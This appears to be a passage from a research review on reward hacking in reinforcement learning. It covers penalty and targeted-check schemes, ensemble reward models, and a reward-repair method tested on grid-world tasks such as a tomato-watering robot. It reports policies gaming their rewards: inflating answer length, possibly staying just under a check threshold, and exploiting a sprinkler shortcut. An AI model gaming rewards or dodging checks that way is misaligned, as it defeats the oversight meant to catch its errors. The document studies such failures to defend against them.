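Frequent mild penalties worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 0.039 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065) for each tenfold increase in p, the probability of a penalty. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because, when penalties are rare and very large, the few answers that happen to receive them can dominate a training update.

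The targeted checks applied to answers that the main reward model scored much higher than a second one did. The researchers set the threshold for this gap so that 5% of answers would be checked, but as the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more often and the share rose to 8.2%. Each targeted check was no more effective than a random one. A policy could also learn to avoid targeted checks by keeping answers just below the threshold, which it couldn't do with random checks. There was a small excess of answers just below the threshold, but this is only weak evidence that the policy was learning to avoid checks.

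Training on the lower of two reward models' scores gave a lower win rate than training on the main reward model alone, with the same KL penalty in both cases. The two reward models had different pretraining but learned from the same preference data. Answers grew to 728 tokens, compared with 420 under the main reward model alone. Both reward models tended to overrate long answers, so writing longer answers was probably an easy way to raise the lower score.

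Training produced about 307,000 answers, so checking 5% of them took about 15,000 true judgements, while the reward model had learned from only 3,000 comparisons. In a separate test without reinforcement learning, reward models trained on more comparisons wasted much less of their gain. The experiment doesn't show whether 15,000 judgements help more as checks or as extra training data.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model without collecting new judgements. The reward model also receives the policy's internal activations. After each training step, it is trained to score its highest-rated answer in each group of answers above its lowest-rated one. This raised win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. But because the labels come from the reward model's own ranking, the update would reinforce a confident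 mistake.

### Repairing the reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use true judgements to change the reward itself. They start with a hand-written reward that is roughly right but easy to exploit, and learn a correction g to add to it. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record k runs of this policy and k runs of a fixed reference policy.
3. Have a labeller compare every run from one policy with every run from the other, which gives k² comparisons.
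4. Fit the correction again, using all the comparisons so far.

The method assumes that most harmful errors are overestimates. The training loss penalises corrections to either run when the hand-written reward ranks a pair correctly, but only corrections to the run the labeller prefers when it ranks the pair wrongly. Suppose the reward gives the policy's run 10 points and the reference run 3, but the labeller prefers the reference run. Raising the reference run by 8 points or lowering the policy's run by 8 would fix the order. The first change adds a penalty proportional to 8² = 64 and the second adds none, so training favours lowering the overrated run.

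In one of the test tasks, a simulated robot has to water all the tomatoes in a grid world, but the hand-written reward also gives it points for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy waters only a few of them. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the correction raised the score of everything the reference policy did, so new policies copied the reference policy and ignored the other tomatoes. Lowering the sprinkler's score instead allowed training to search for better behaviour than the reference policy's.

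Learning a reward from scratch failed in a different way. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model rewarded the robot every time it entered a square with a tomato, instead of only the first time, so the robot stayed on one tomato.

The researchers used 361 comparisons per round in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Over nine seeds, repair did significantly better than each of four alternatives at some point in every task except traffic. After the first round of comparisons, none of the alternatives did significantly better than repair in any task. All the labels were simulated. In the tomato task, small increases in label noise did no harm, but doubling the noise setting reduced performance.

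Repair worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with the usual one, because the reference only had to provide a useful contrast, not a policy to stay close to. A poor initial reward was a bigger problem. When the researchers replaced the hand-written reward with a random network, repair didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task.

They also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the true return stayed the same or improved. In the insulin task, it eventually fell, so the repaired reward still contained errors that longer training could exploit.
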